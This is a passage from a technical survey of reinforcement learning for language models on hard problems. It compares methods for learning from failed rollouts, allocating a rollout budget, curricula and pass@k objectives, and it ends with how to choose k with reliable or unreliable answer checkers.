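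PPO can also update on such groups, because it compares rewards with a second model's predictions instead of a group average. If that model predicts a lower chance of success after a certain step, PPO can penalize the step. But the predictions are useful only if the second model has learned from successes elsewhere what a promising solution looks like.

Penalizing a wrong answer provides little information about the right one. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this from the formula for the update. Penalizing a sampled token moves probability to the other tokens, favoring those that were already likely, whether or not they are correct. Suppose one wrong token has a probability of 60%, another wrong token has 39% and the correct one has 1%. If the model samples the first token and training penalizes it slightly, about 99.5% of the probability that token loses goes to the other wrong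 token.

Penalizing more wrong answers doesn't solve this by itself. If p is exactly zero, every answer the model can produce is wrong, and the effects of penalizing them cancel out on average. The updates can still make the outputs more varied, which may help when a correct answer is rare but possible.

Large penalties can also damage the model. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested a method that trains a model to get at least one of several samples right. Because nearly all attempts failed, the method applied very large penalties, and the model began to repeat the same characters. Limiting more strictly how far the model could move from its starting point prevented the repetition, but the model still didn't learn the task.

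Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two methods that score individual steps. These methods sample several completions from just before a step and several from just after it, then compare the success rates. If all the completions fail, the difference is zero, so the step gets no score either.

Training on pass@k directly has a similar limitation. The gradient of pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times the gradient of p. A larger k gives more weight to hard problems, but when no rollout succeeds, there is still no estimate of the gradient of p to weight. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, optimizing pass@k with larger k made fewer hard problems solvable than ordinary RL did.

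To learn more from failed groups, training needs information beyond the final reward, such as what happened during the attempts. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, trained models to do simulated household chores and online shopping. When every attempt in a group failed, they favored attempts in which more of the actions led to something new. This improved results in both settings, especially on hard tasks. However, when the researchers resumed failed attempts from where the models had stopped, those in which more of the actions had led to something new were not significantly more likely to succeed. The method seems to encourage exploration rather than identify which failures came close to success.

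Correct answers are another source of information. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model predict what could go wrong before it started a task. They trained it to match the predictions the same model made after seeing the failed attempt and the correct answer. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, every rollout failed in 98% of the groups. Ordinary RL ended with a success rate of 0.0%, while RL with the added predictions reached 60.6% using the same number of rollouts. This doesn't show that a model can learn enough from failures alone, because the correct answer gave it information that ordinary rewards don't contain.

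Luo and colleagues instead store the model's past successes and use them to correct later failures on the same problem. This makes better use of a rare success, but the model still has to solve the problem once first.

### Why long tasks rarely produce a success

If a task needs H correct actions in a row and the model gets each one right with probability ε, its success rate is ε^H. Yang and colleagues use this model to calculate how long training has to wait for a reward. With N rollouts per group, the expected number of groups until one contains a success is

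1 / [1 − (1 − ε^H)^N]

which is at least 1/(N × ε^H). For groups of eight:

| Steps H | Success rate at ε = 0.9 | Groups needed on average | Success rate at ε = 0.95 | Groups needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 1.5 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 7.7% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 4,700 | 0.6% | 22 |

The calculation assumes that one wrong action ruins the attempt. Success rates fall more slowly with length on tasks where the model can notice and correct its mistakes. If practice on shorter tasks raised ε from 0.9 to 0.95, the expected wait on a 100-step task would fall from about 4,700 groups to 22.

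### Is the base model's pass@k a ceiling?

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that can generate tokens in any order, treats pass@k as effectively an upper bound on the solutions RL can reach. It argues that RL can reinforce correct reasoning only if the model samples it during training. That is true of ordinary RLVR, but the samples come from the current model, which changes with every update. Training on one problem can raise or lower the success rate on another because both use the same network.

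A modest amount of such transfer could make a large difference. A problem with p = 0.0001 has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 160 attempts. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 0.02 after five passes, the remaining 120 attempts have a 91% chance of including a success, which RL can then reinforce directly.

The run that Li and colleagues measured suggests that some kind of transfer is common. At one point in the first pass, nearly all groups contained only failed rollouts, yet soon at least 40% of the rollouts were contributing a gradient. Many problems must have become easier before the model had earned a reward on them. Some of this improvement probably came just from learning to present answers in the right format.

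#### When theory predicts transfer

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyze a task in which a model must apply a series of operations in the right order. Their simplified network can already perform each operation and only has to learn to combine them. They prove that RL can learn short series, but that the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small for series beyond a certain length.

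Training on a mixture of lengths can overcome this barrier if the lengths increase gradually, because progress on each length makes the next one solvable often enough to give a learning signal. If the gap between lengths is large, performance stalls for a long time and may then improve suddenly.

The ε^H model gives a rough idea of why the gap matters. If a model solves tasks of a certain length half the time, it should solve tasks twice as long 25% of the time, but tasks ten times as long only 0.1% of the time. With groups of eight rollouts, RL gets a steady signal from the tasks that are twice as long and almost none from those that are ten times as long.

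Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply numbers. When the training problems covered a gradual range of lengths, the model learned shorter numbers first and then longer ones. When there were wide gaps between lengths, it went for long periods without progress on the longer numbers and sometimes never learned them.

Even when successes are common, RL may not learn the right method from them. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) find that RL reinforces a step if the model is more likely to reach a correct final answer when it takes that step than when it doesn't. If every correct step has a clear advantage, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

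Without a clear advantage, the number can grow exponentially. In one example, the model has to work out whether a certain value appears an odd or even number of times in a hidden selection of bits. A wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so many groups contain both right and wrong answers, but the rewards give almost no information about which bits to select.

The base model can also determine which method training settles on. In another example, a model that initially chose the correct step more than a third of the time learned to solve the task perfectly, while one that chose it less often settled on a method that was right only half the time. These results don't account for the number of rollouts needed to find a success, because the theory assumes that sampling continues until one appears. On a long task, that could take far more rollouts than any real budget allows.

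#### Where transfer worked

The experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh are a clear counterexample to the claim that RL has a fixed ceiling. The model has to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, and the graph has ten branches of ten points each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path in training, so ordinary RL had nothing to reinforce. The three more elaborate methods they tried also failed.

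They then made half of the training puzzles easier, with five branches of five points each, and left the RL method unchanged. The model learned to solve the original puzzles, reaching about 85%. A model trained only on the easier puzzles reached about 65% on the original ones, although it had never been trained on a ten-branch graph.

Other easy puzzles didn't help. When the puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When each branch had only two points, it learned to look up the endpoint directly and never learned to backtrack. Mixing all the versions worked, so the researchers suggest including a wide range of difficulties when it isn't clear which one will help.

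#### Where transfer failed

Results on ordinary mathematics are less encouraging. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, then repeated the training with 256 easier problems added. Before training, the model's success rate on the easier problems was about 30% in one version and 60% in another. Adding the 30% problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but pass@32 soon leveled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. Adding the 60% problems left even fewer hard problems solvable.

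They attribute this to ray interference, in which RL keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of those that don't. A smaller test paired one hard problem with one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while an equally easy but closely related problem slowed it much less.

Transfer between hard problems also seems limited. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports little or no improvement on hard problems, even when training focused on them. The small gains carried over to other hard problems and raised pass@k, but with longer training the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones.

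In the physics experiment from *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard problems. The model's success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but the model didn't improve on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set. The run had at most 60 updates, so longer training might still help on other problems.

The base model's pass@k is therefore not always a ceiling on what RL can achieve. It is a reasonable guide for short runs on varied problems, where learning to solve one problem helps little with the others. It can greatly underestimate what RL can achieve when easier and harder problems call for the same procedure, as in the graph puzzles, or when a run is long enough for gains to build on each other.

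To tell which applies, a developer can leave some hard problems out of training and retest them at several points during the run, with new samples from the base model as a control. If success rates on these problems rise, training on the other problems is helping, and some problems that first looked out of reach may now be worth adding. If the rates stay near zero, more passes over the same data are unlikely to help, and the developer will need hints, easier versions of the hard problems, or more rollouts on them.

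## Spending a fixed rollout budget on harder problems

A developer with a fixed rollout budget can move unneeded rollouts from easy problems to hard ones, make a first success more likely, or change what the reward favors. The test for each method is whether it beats ordinary GRPO with the same compute, and at which k.

A rollout budget can be measured in rollouts, tokens or accelerator hours, and two allocations that match on one measure can differ on another. Suppose each rollout takes 1,000 tokens on an easy problem and 4,000 on a hard one. Eight rollouts on each problem use 40,000 tokens in total. Moving four rollouts from the easy problem to the hard one keeps the total at 16 rollouts but raises token use to 52,000.

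### Moving rollouts between problems

Li and colleagues treat the allocation as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. An item is a problem together with a number of rollouts, N. Its weight is N, and its value is

value = [1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N] × p(1 − p)²

The first factor is the chance of a mixed group, and the second is an estimate of how much one update would raise the success rate p. The method, Knapsack RL, chooses N for each problem to maximize the batch's total value while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed. Each problem gets between 2 and 128 rollouts.

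To derive the second factor, suppose the model gives every possible answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities, as it does for tokens. When the model samples the correct answer, an update with a learning rate of 1 and an advantage of 1 raises that answer's score by 1 − p. The slope of p as a function of the score is p(1 − p), so p rises by about p(1 − p)². This increase is largest at p = 1/3.

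The estimate is rough. It omits the further increase in p that comes from the update lowering the scores of wrong answers. If one wrong answer held all the remaining probability, the true increase would be twice the estimate. GRPO also gives rare successes an advantage well above 1, so the formula probably underestimates the benefit of training on hard problems.

An extra rollout raises the chance of a mixed group by p^N(1 − p) + (1 − p)^N × p. The last column multiplies this by p(1 − p)² to show where one more rollout would help most if every problem already had eight:

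| Success rate p | p(1 − p)² | Chance of a mixed group, N = 8 | Value added by a ninth rollout (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 7.7% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 57.0% | 3.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.148 | 96.1% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 99.2% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 57.0% | 0.4 |

The formula therefore favors moderately hard problems over very hard ones. A problem with p = 0.1 would get 43 rollouts before one with p = 0.01 got its ninth.

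Because p is unknown, the training program uses each problem's observed success rate from the previous pass through the training set. A problem with no successes then has a value of zero and would get only the minimum. To avoid this, Knapsack RL estimates how many rollouts the other problems need and shares the rest among the unsolved ones. In one example, 64 rollouts go to eight problems. The model always solves six of them, solves the seventh 90% of the time and has never solved the eighth. The extra rule cuts the seventh problem's share from 50 rollouts to 23 and raises the eighth's from 2 to 29. Training became unstable when Li and colleagues removed the rule.

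In their experiments, problems got eight rollouts on average, but some got as many as 93. With 93 rollouts, a problem with p = 0.01 has a 61% chance of at least one success, compared with 8% for eight rollouts. At p = 0.001, the chance with 93 rollouts is only 9%. Reallocation can therefore produce a success on many problems with p near 0.01, but on few with p near 0.001.

The share of rollouts that contributed a gradient rose by about 20% to 40%. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and a science test, with 16 samples per problem:

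| Starting model | GRPO | Knapsack RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9 | 49.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.2 | 45.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 | 61.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.2 | 47.5 | 2.3 |

Li and colleagues report gains of about 2 to 4 points. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, they give a GRPO average of 59.2, which would make the gain 2.7 points. But GRPO's scores on the individual benchmarks average 61.3 when AIME counts twice, as it does in the other rows of the table.

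The full budget for both Knapsack RL and GRPO was 2,048 rollouts per step. With half that budget, Knapsack RL scored 45.5 using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about the same as GRPO with the full budget, while GRPO fell to 39.8. For the same number of sampling rounds, Knapsack RL also did better than GRPO with dynamic sampling, which scored 46.2. Dynamic sampling discards groups with identical rewards and samples more problems until the batch is full.

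These are all pass@1 results, so they don't show whether the model can solve more problems. At the end of training, 3,596 of the 17,917 training problems had a recorded success rate of zero, compared with 3,793 under GRPO, but part of this small difference may come from sampling those problems more often. The number of problems that the model always solved rose by about 600, which means that much of the improvement was on problems it could already solve.

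### Deciding during the step

Success rates from the previous pass can be out of date. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with AERO, a method that splits each step into two stages. Every problem first gets eight rollouts. Each problem with no success then gets two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget, an average of 16 rollouts per problem, runs out.

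AERO also leaves many rollouts out of the update. When fewer than half of a problem's rollouts succeed, it keeps all the successes and an equal number of failures. It does this because the squared size of the gradient has a bound proportional to the share of successes times the share of failures. That product is 0.11 for one success and seven failures, and 0.25 for one of each. A larger gradient isn't always better, since a single failure is a noisy sample of what goes wrong.

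If a group still has identical rewards, AERO replaces its average reward with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c of the n rollouts succeeded. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, the average becomes 0.1 instead of zero, so each failure gets a slightly negative score. Like other penalties on failed groups, this penalty gives the model little information about the right answer.

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Minutes per step | Compute per step (petaFLOPs) | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
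|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 34.3 | 3,627 | 34.0% | 60.9% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 23.7 | 1,863 | 32.1% | 59.5% |
| AERO, average of 16 rollouts | 19.1 | 1,811 | 34.5% | 61.2% |

AERO's accuracy is only half a point higher than GRPO's with the same number of rollouts, a difference that could be noise (p = 0.28), but it is 2.4 points higher with the same compute (p = 0.004). AERO saves compute only in the updates, which use 4.6 rollouts per problem on average, since generating the rollouts takes the same compute under both methods. On a 7-billion-parameter model, AERO again halved the compute, and accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.0%.

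Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, choose rollouts one at a time. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts with a uniform prior for each problem's success rate and updates it after every rollout. To decide which problem to sample next, it works backward from the end of the budget. The value of sampling a problem is

estimated p × (value of the state after a success) + (1 − estimated p) × (value of the state after a failure)

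A final state is worth more when the problem with the least varied rewards has a more balanced mix of successes and failures. The researchers calculate the best choice for every possible state before training, then look up each decision in a table during training. But the table grows quickly with the number of problems and rollouts. Counting symmetric states separately, four problems sharing 16 rollouts have about 735,000 possible states, and eight problems sharing 32 have over two trillion.

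Test accuracy rose in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, four datasets and three versions of GRPO. The gains ranged from 0.15 to 11.2 points and were larger on datasets whose problems varied more in difficulty. That makes sense, because moving rollouts between problems can't help if every problem needs the same number.

The size of the gains is less certain. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose the rule for valuing final states from six candidates by comparing test scores, which favors their method. The largest gain also came on a test set that, judging by its scores, has only 170 questions, so each score has a standard error of more than 3 points.

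### Using larger groups for every problem

A developer can also give every problem more rollouts. If the total per step is fixed, each step then covers fewer problems. The table shows what happens to 2,048 rollouts on problems with p = 0.01:

| Rollouts per problem | Problems per step | Chance of a mixed group | Expected mixed groups per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 7.7% | 19.8 |
| 32 | 64 | 27.5% | 17.6 |
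| 128 | 16 | 72.4% | 11.6 |
| 512 | 4 | 99.4% | 4.0 |

The expected number of successes is about 20 in every row, whatever the group size. With larger groups, those successes fall into fewer groups, and each is compared with more failures. This uses more of the failed rollouts and estimates the average reward more accurately. But training returns to each problem less often, and on easy problems most of the extra rollouts add little.

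Most comparisons of group sizes keep the number of training steps fixed, so the larger group also uses more compute. In Zhang and colleagues' test, going from 8 to 16 rollouts nearly doubled the compute and raised accuracy by 1.9 points and pass@8 by 1.4. The test doesn't show whether training twice as long with eight rollouts would have done better.

Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, also doubled the group size in four runs, with two models and two training sets. Pass@32 rose by 5.9 and 4.8 points in two of the runs and fell by 0.4 and 3.9 in the others. For the smaller model, the larger groups took 66% more time. Doubling the group size is therefore a slow and unreliable way to make more problems solvable.

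### Making the first success more likely

For the hardest problems, raising the success rate p helps far more than moving rollouts to them from easier problems. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures goes from 0.8% to 34%. Raising p usually takes information that the final reward doesn't contain.

#### Partial solutions

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.08% of attempts. If the prompt includes the first 15 steps, only five remain, and the success rate rises to 17%. A group of eight attempts then has a 77% chance of containing both successes and failures, compared with 0.6% without the hint.

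Even if the model learns to do the last five steps perfectly, it will solve the whole problem without a hint only 0.5% of the time. The developer can then show just the first ten steps, which brings the success rate back to 17%, and keep shortening the hint until none is left. Researchers call this a reverse curriculum. It needs a worked solution for every problem, and the calculation assumes that practice on the later steps doesn't make the model worse at the earlier ones.

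#### A few solutions from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses far fewer worked solutions. Each of its three rounds works as follows:

1. Sample up to 256 answers per training problem, with three random seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. Have a stronger model write solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the current model solves only after more than 32 attempts or not at all, and fine-tune the model on them.
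3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest but leaves enough solvable ones to produce mixed groups.

The study tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points, a difference of 10.3 points.

The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. Some of the 226 gains were probably luck, but luck alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so the net improvement is well supported.

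The size of the improvement is harder to judge:

- The study counts 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but that model's pass@256 scores imply only 53.
- DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B starts with a pass@1 of just 15.2% on MATH500. Li and colleagues measured 81.4% on MATH for a much smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model was probably running out of tokens or giving answers in a format that the checker rejected, and training may have corrected that.
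- Pass@1 after curriculum training differs between two of the study's tables, by almost 18 points in one case, so pass@256 is the safer result.

The study doesn't compare how much compute the methods use. Sorting about 1,950 training problems takes up to 1.5 million samples per round, the same number as 96 GRPO passes over those problems with groups of eight. Stopping at each problem's first success would greatly reduce that number. The study also doesn't test the teacher's solutions and the curriculum separately, so we don't know which mattered more.

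#### Revising failed attempts

*LatentRevise* uses only the correct answer, which the verifier already has. When every rollout in a group fails, the method takes the first 80% of one failed attempt and represents each token as a list of numbers, as the model does internally. Over ten steps, it adjusts these numbers to make the correct answer more likely and the original ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending. If it reaches the correct answer, the method converts the adjusted numbers back into tokens and adds the solution to the group.

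About 40% of the previously unsolved problems got at least one correct answer this way. The table shows pass@32 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500. "Hard problems" are those that the base model failed 32 times.

| Model and training problems | Base model | GRPO, N = 8 | GRPO, N = 16 | LatentRevise, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hard problems | 46.7 | 44.8 | 50.7 | 53.5 |
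| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, all problems | 46.7 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, hard problems | 64.4 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, all problems | 64.4 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 71.3 |

Guo and colleagues also report training times for the first row. GRPO took 5.8 hours with eight rollouts and 9.6 with 16, while LatentRevise took 7.2, so it beat GRPO with 16 rollouts in 25% less time. The margin is small, however, and comes mostly from three problems on AIME 2025. After the larger model was trained on hard problems, its pass@32 was less than a point above the base model's.

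The method might also teach bad reasoning. It has access to the answer and checks only the final result, so a revised attempt can reach the answer without a valid argument. To limit this, the method moves the numbers toward those of real tokens with each adjustment. Without this constraint, pass@32 fell from 53.5% to 26.1%, perhaps because the adjusted numbers encoded the answer directly rather than through readable reasoning.

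#### Rewards for subtasks

On a long task, a verifier can reward partial progress. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent tasks and another to solve them, in simulated homes, science experiments and phone apps. The first model carries out its own task and saves the environment's state after each subtask. The second earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and otherwise the fraction of saved states it reached.

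This gives GRPO something to compare even when every rollout fails. Let q_j be the probability that a failed rollout completes exactly j subtasks. In a group of N failures, all rewards are equal with probability

the sum over j of q_j^N

Suppose failed rollouts complete zero, one or two subtasks with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%. If the reward increases with each completed subtask, all eight rollouts in a group of failures get the same reward only 0.4% of the time. If only full success is rewarded, they always do.

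| Environment | Success rate without subtasks | Success rate with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.7% | 84.3% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 24.7% | 42.9% |
| AppWorld (phone apps) | 45.8% | 59.7% |

The gains may not come from the reward alone. The first model also gets a higher reward for tasks with more subtasks, so the two versions trained on different tasks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They report single-attempt success rates, which don't show how many more tasks the model could solve with many attempts.

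The reward also doesn't distinguish a complete success from an attempt that reaches every saved state but fails the final task, because both earn 1. In the DELTA experiments, too, partial credit got training started but led to almost no complete solutions.

This approach needs no human-written tasks or solutions, but it does need an environment that a program can reset and compare with saved states. A mathematics problem with a single final answer has no such states to check.

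### Training on pass@k directly

Training can also reward a set of k attempts if at least one succeeds. This multiplies each problem's usual update by k(1 − p)^(k − 1). At k = 8, this enlarges the update for problems with p below about 0.26 and shrinks it for easier ones.

The weight alone exaggerates how much the hardest problems gain, because the gradient of p is itself small when successes are rare. In the simple model used for Knapsack RL, it is proportional to p(1 − p):

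| Success rate p | Weight at k = 8 | Signal for pass@1 | Signal for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | nearly 0 | 0.09 | nearly 0 |

The main effect is to remove most of the signal from problems the model already solves often. The overtraining study's method does something similar by skipping updates on these problems.

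#### How the reward works

Walder and Karkhanis turn this into a score for each rollout. They take every group of k rollouts that includes it and measure how much the group's best reward would drop without it. When rewards are 0 or 1, a failed rollout scores zero, and a successful one gains score only from groups where all the other rollouts fail.

Suppose a problem has 16 rollouts, scored in groups of k = 8. If only one rollout succeeds, it is the only success in every group that contains it. With four successes, each is the only one in 12% of its groups, and with eight, in 0.1%. With ten or more, there are too few failures to fill the other seven places, so no success is ever the only one in its group and learning on that problem stops.

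They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 rollouts per problem and changed only the k in the objective:

| Model and test | Pass@1, trained with k = 1 | Pass@1, trained with k = 8 | Pass@16, trained with k = 1 | Pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
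| Llama, HumanEval | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

Training with k = 8 therefore lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. An earlier method that sets k to the full 16 did worse than k = 8 on both measures, probably because 16 rollouts contain only one group of 16, which makes the estimate noisy.

The loss of pass@1 may be avoidable. When Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, pass@1 matched that of ordinary training and pass@k was higher at every larger k they tested.

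#### Is pass@k a good objective?

One objection is that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a lack of exploration but is a poor objective for correcting it. For a single problem, its expected gradient points in the same direction as that of pass@1, so it adds no information about where an undiscovered solution might be. The signal also vanishes as the success rate p approaches zero, when exploration matters most.

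The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in colored grids. Gemma solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with ordinary training and 84% when trained with k = 8. Its pass@1 on separate test puzzles also rose from 2% to 27%. With a reward for varied outputs, it solved only 25% of the training puzzles. Each run continued until it stopped improving, so the total number of rollouts may have differed.

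The objection is correct about a single problem, but the same network learns from all the problems. Giving less weight to easy problems keeps the model's outputs more varied, and that variety can lead to a first success on a problem the model hadn't solved before. Qu and colleagues' experiments on hard mathematics problems showed that this doesn't always happen. A pass@k objective is therefore worth trying when the model occasionally solves the hard problems, but problems it never solves need another source of information.

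### Gains and costs compared

None of these comparisons uses both equal accelerator hours and a k above 32, so it remains unclear which method makes the most problems solvable with a given amount of compute. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Method | What it needs besides rollouts | Gain over the comparison method | Equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack RL (Li and colleagues) | Success rates from the previous pass | 0.6 to 3.8 at pass@1 | Equal rollouts, tokens not compared |
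| AERO (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing | 0.5 and 1.1 at pass@1, 0.3 and 1.4 at pass@8 | Equal rollouts, about half the compute |
| AdaRoll-GRPO (Moradi Kalarde and colleagues) | A decision table calculated in advance | 0.15 to 11.2 at pass@1 | Equal rollouts |
| Teacher-guided curriculum (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*) | 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round | 10.3 at pass@256 | No, sorting the problems takes many extra samples |
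| LatentRevise (Guo and colleagues), 1.5B model on hard problems | The correct answers | 8.7 at pass@32 over N = 8, and 2.8 over N = 16 | 24% more time than N = 8, 25% less than N = 16 |
| Subtask rewards (Liu and colleagues) | An environment with states that a program can save and compare | 14 to 19 at pass@1 over the version without subtasks | Not established |
| Pass@k objective with k = 8 (Walder and Karkhanis), MATH and HumanEval | A choice of k | 5 to 11 at pass@16, with a loss of 1.5 to 3.8 at pass@1 | Equal rollouts per problem |

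## Choosing k and a cost measure for the decision at hand

The right k depends on how the attempts will be used. Extra attempts help when a program can pick out a correct one, but they help much less when a person has to trust a single answer.

### With a reliable check

Some tasks have a check that almost never accepts a wrong answer, such as a formal proof checker. Pass@k then measures what a user would actually get, as long as k is the number of attempts the user can pay for:

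k = budget per problem / (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it)

With a budget of $5 per problem, attempts at $0.02 each and free checking, k is 250. If checking each attempt takes $1 of an engineer's time, k falls to 4.

The budget k is a maximum, because the user can stop at the first success. On a problem with success rate p, the average number of attempts is [1 − (1 − p)^k]/p. With p = 0.05 and k = 100, the user has a 99.4% chance of finding a solution and makes about 20 attempts on average.

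The pass@k curve also shows how much each extra solution costs when raising k. Suppose pass@100 is 80% and pass@200 is 82%. Only problems still unsolved after the first hundred attempts need more, so the second hundred adds about 19 attempts per problem in the whole set, or 950 per extra solution. At $0.02 an attempt, each extra solution costs about $19.

Attempts saved on easy problems can go to harder ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, simulated this on CodeContests, using each problem's public tests as the check. Stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss, and using the saved attempts on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about 0.4 points on average. *More Bang for the Buck* recommends moving to another unsolved problem after each failure instead of staying with one until it is solved. This worked better over a range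 of budgets, even with a checker that made errors.

### Without a reliable check

When there is no way to tell which attempt is correct, the useful figure is the accuracy of the answer the system returns. The simplest way to choose that answer is a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer among the attempts.

With enough samples, the vote picks the model's most probable answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 20% and no wrong answer has more than 1%, the vote will almost always be right, although a single attempt fails 80% of the time. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, the vote picks the wrong one, even though pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Iyengar found that, on MATH problems, the accuracy of voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample reached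 98%.

Recent systems also have a gap, even with far fewer samples:

- Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 contest mathematics questions.
- Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, tested agents that search for information over many steps. They trained a small network to choose among the runs by comparing the evidence each had found.
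- Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared ways of choosing among five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.
- *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data tables.

| Task | Single attempt | Majority vote | Other selector | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics, 16 samples (Ma and Zhang) | | 78.4% | | 87.7% |
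| Search, 16 runs (Zhou and colleagues) | 59.7% | 75.5% | 78.6% | |
| Programming, 5 samples (Hu) | 72.3% | | 75.8% (language model), 80.5% (public tests) | 84.1% |
| Data tables (*GRACE*) | 62.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% | 77.6% |

The last column shows the most any selector could achieve with the same samples. On the contest questions, a perfect selector would correct only 43% of the wrong votes, because in the other cases none of the 16 samples had the right answer.

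A selector can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In Hu's test of 2,888 cases, a language model that chose among the programs corrected 199 failures but replaced 98 correct programs with wrong ones. Selecting with the public tests corrected 235 failures and replaced no correct programs with wrong ones. Tests written by the model itself were much less useful, raising accuracy by only 2.7 points. Their verdicts matched the official ones for 53% of programs, compared with 93% for the public tests.

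The gap isn't always large. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Hu found that all five samples gave the same answer 88% of the time. A perfect selector would have gained only 3 points, and language models used as selectors lowered the score. On the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that selection achieved about 95% of the score a perfect selector would have reached with the same candidates. Each puzzle comes with solved examples that the selector can test candidates against.

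A comparison between voting and pass@k should use the same number of samples for both, and typical runs rather than the best ones. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered gpt-oss-120b in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. Voting over eight attempts solved 39.3 problems on average across 21 runs and 42 in the best run, while the organizers put pass@20 at about 45.5 problems. Using the best run makes the gap look too small. Comparing eight attempts with 20 also inflates the gap, because pass@k rises with more attempts.

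### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Many checkers are neither perfect nor useless. Suppose a system samples until the checker accepts an answer and then returns it. If p is the model's true success rate, and f and r are again the checker's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, each sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = p(1 − r), and accepted at all with probability s = a + (1 − p)f. The chance of returning a correct answer within N samples is

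(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

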